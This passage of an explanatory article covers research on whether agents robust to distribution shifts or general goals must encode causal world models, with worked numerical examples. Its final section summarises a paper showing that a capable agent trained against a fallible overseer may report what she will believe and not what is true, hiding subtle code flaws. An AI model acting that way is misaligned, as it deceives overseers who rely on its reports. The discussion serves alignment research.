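If an undemanding job causes both exercise and good sleep, the program gives the same answers as it does for Y → X. But the theorem also requires the program to cope with changes to the job. If everyone had an undemanding job, 80% would sleep well in the common-cause model, so the program would assign demanding tasks. It would not assign them if jobs had no influence on sleep.

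In larger graphs, the outsider works backwards from the utility. After finding how sleep responds to its direct causes, he can find how each of those responds to its own causes, while holding the variables off the path fixed. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the same intuition, that to control the utility under any disturbance, an agent must account for the utility's causes, then their causes, and so on.

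An outsider can infer less from an imperfect agent. If the program's regret can be as high as 0.02, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.725 and q = 0.775 when the true value of p is 0.8. The outsider would then put p between 0.77 and 0.83. Richens and Everitt prove that such errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and that weak arrows may be impossible to detect. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

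### What passive training leaves open

Now suppose the program has learned only from the survey. All three models fit its data, and they agree on what to do as long as nothing changes. People who exercise should get demanding tasks, which earn 0.8 on average, and the others should get routine ones. Then the firm makes everyone exercise. These are the regrets for each choice the program could make:

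| Tasks after the change | Regret if X → Y | Regret if Y → X or a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All demanding | 0 | 0.1 |
| All routine | 0.2 | 0 |
| Demanding for a random two thirds | 0.067 | 0.067 |

The program's choice cannot depend on which model is true, so no learner can guarantee a regret below 0.067 in all three cases. If two models fit the data equally well but opposite decisions are better under each, by margins g₁ and g₂, the lowest regret a learner can guarantee is g₁g₂/(g₁ + g₂). This formula also gives the regret of 0.078 for treating 72% of the cholestyramine patients.

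A learner can still do well by luck or because it has a suitable bias. Richens and Everitt note that neural networks may rely on many kinds of bias that nobody can express as a causal graph. Such a bias acts as an assumption that nobody can check from the survey.

More data can also help, even without any record of utilities. For example, a trial that improved people's sleep would show whether sleep affects exercise. Richens and Everitt similarly note that when a program predicts a label from other features, unlabelled examples collected after a shift in the labels can, in principle, reveal that the labels cause the features.

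A complete set of optimal policies almost always determines the effects of actions, while passive records almost never do. This is because each policy is optimal under some intervention, and so carries information about that intervention's effects. Richens and Everitt suggest that training an agent for reward in many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model. They add that the incentive is useless if the training data don't identify the model.

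### World models inside goal-directed agents

The later paper *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is about agents that face new goals instead of new conditions. The environment has finitely many states, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

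One method extracts the environment's transition probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot will push a stiff door 100 times, and must first bet on whether it will open more than k times or at most k times. If, as k increases, a good robot switches its bet from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is about 80, the door opens on about 80% of pushes.

If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the extracted value is at most

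√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.19 when n is 11, 0.06 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. An agent that succeeds at long tasks must therefore have an accurate model encoded in its policy, even if it fails fairly often. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the bound is nearly five times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

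The result also does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent's choice between two actions can show which is more likely to succeed, but it does not usefully narrow down either probability. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind does not have to contain a world model.

In the experiments, agents learned from records of random actions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound did not guarantee that the extracted probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

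The agent sees the whole state, including everything that could influence both its action and what follows, so the confounding in the bear's forest does not arise here. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent that sees only part of the state would have to learn about hidden variables.

The extracted model covers the agent's own actions but not every intervention. Suppose a boiler's pressure and its gauge reading change within the same time step. The transition probabilities don't show which one causes the other. An agent that controls the boiler only through its valves doesn't need to know this unless someone jams the gauge. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

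### Few shifts, unknown shifts and lookup tables

The theorem on robust agents assumes that the agent does well under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Real agents meet only a few of these. If the firm's program has only dealt with everyone exercising, its decisions show only whether p is above or below 0.6. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

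Real agents also have to find out what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this only makes the task harder. An agent that succeeds without being told about the shift could also succeed when told, by ignoring the information, so it needs at least as much knowledge as an agent that is told. But an agent that isn't told must learn about the shift from what it observes afterwards. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that see only their own history, so any knowledge they have of the environment must be in their memory.

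Observations may not identify the shift either. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describe a fair coin that starts landing heads 75% of the time. Something may be turning half the tails into heads, or it may be turning all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Both changes produce the same results for this coin, but a coin that landed heads 90% of the time would land heads 95% of the time after the first change and 55% after the second. Ceriscioli and Mohan propose that agents keep a probability for each possible shift and update it along with their beliefs about the state. They prove that a standard family of planning methods still works when agents do this.

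Another objection is that an agent can have the right policies without representing any causes. A table listing the best task for each mixture would satisfy the theorem without containing anything like a graph. Richens and Everitt claim only that the policies and the causal model contain the same information. Richens and colleagues likewise say that their proof does not show that an agent uses the encoded model to plan. The objection matters to anyone hoping to find a causal graph inside a neural network, but it does not weaken the conclusion about passive training, because filling in the table requires information that the survey doesn't contain.

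### Decisions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt's proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that influence the utility. This assumption fits a program that labels images, but not a robot that moves objects or a car whose route affects traffic. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption mainly simplified the proof. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves the same result without it and applies the result to tasks with many successive decisions.

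The outsider again looks for switching points. In an example from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), an agent's decision affects X, and the outsider wants to know whether X affects Y. The agent in effect earns 1 if its decision matches Y, and it prefers to choose 0 when X is set to 0. The outsider then sets X to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 1. The agent switches at q = 5/7, where q × P(Y=0 | do(X=0)) = 1/2, so P(Y=0 | do(X=0)) is 0.7. The same procedure with X set to 1 gives 0.1, so X does affect Y.

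Besides the list of variables and the utility function, the algorithm in that paper requires the outsider to know which variables the decision responds to, which it directly affects, and what else directly affects those. The algorithm does not recover how the directly affected variables respond to their causes. It also requires an agent that is exactly optimal under every shift. When these conditions hold, one robust agent can be enough to recover the rest of the model and find the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

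### An agent that knows the truth but doesn't report it

If a capable agent must have learned how its environment works, people might hope to learn about the environment by asking it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) examine whether training can make an agent answer honestly about things its developers can't observe. Like Richens and Everitt, they define an agent as a policy oracle. They call it robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every shift, and they call an answer honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable.

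Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the agent's utility is known. Friedl and colleagues point out that an agent may acquire a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. Suppose an engineer rewards an agent when its verdict on whether a piece of code is correct matches her own. Whenever she is right, the agent can earn full reward either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what she will think. These two policies give different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for her to notice.

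Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this situation:

- If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will report what she will think, because honest answers would sometimes cost it reward.
- If she makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce either kind.

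The agent's goal is ambiguous in much the same way as the choice between two causal models that fit the same records. The agent may model the code perfectly and still give the engineer's verdict.

Extracting a causal model from an agent's decisions also requires knowing the agent's utility. Suppose the firm's program valued a routine task at 0.5 instead of 0.6. If 80% of people would sleep well after exercising, the program would switch tasks at q = 0.625. An outsider who assumed a value of 0.6 would calculate that 96% would sleep well.

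The second result doesn't establish how likely the dishonest agent is. It applies only to training that depends on behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out a method that favours honest agents on other grounds. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on training that uses evidence from inside the network but don't offer a solution.
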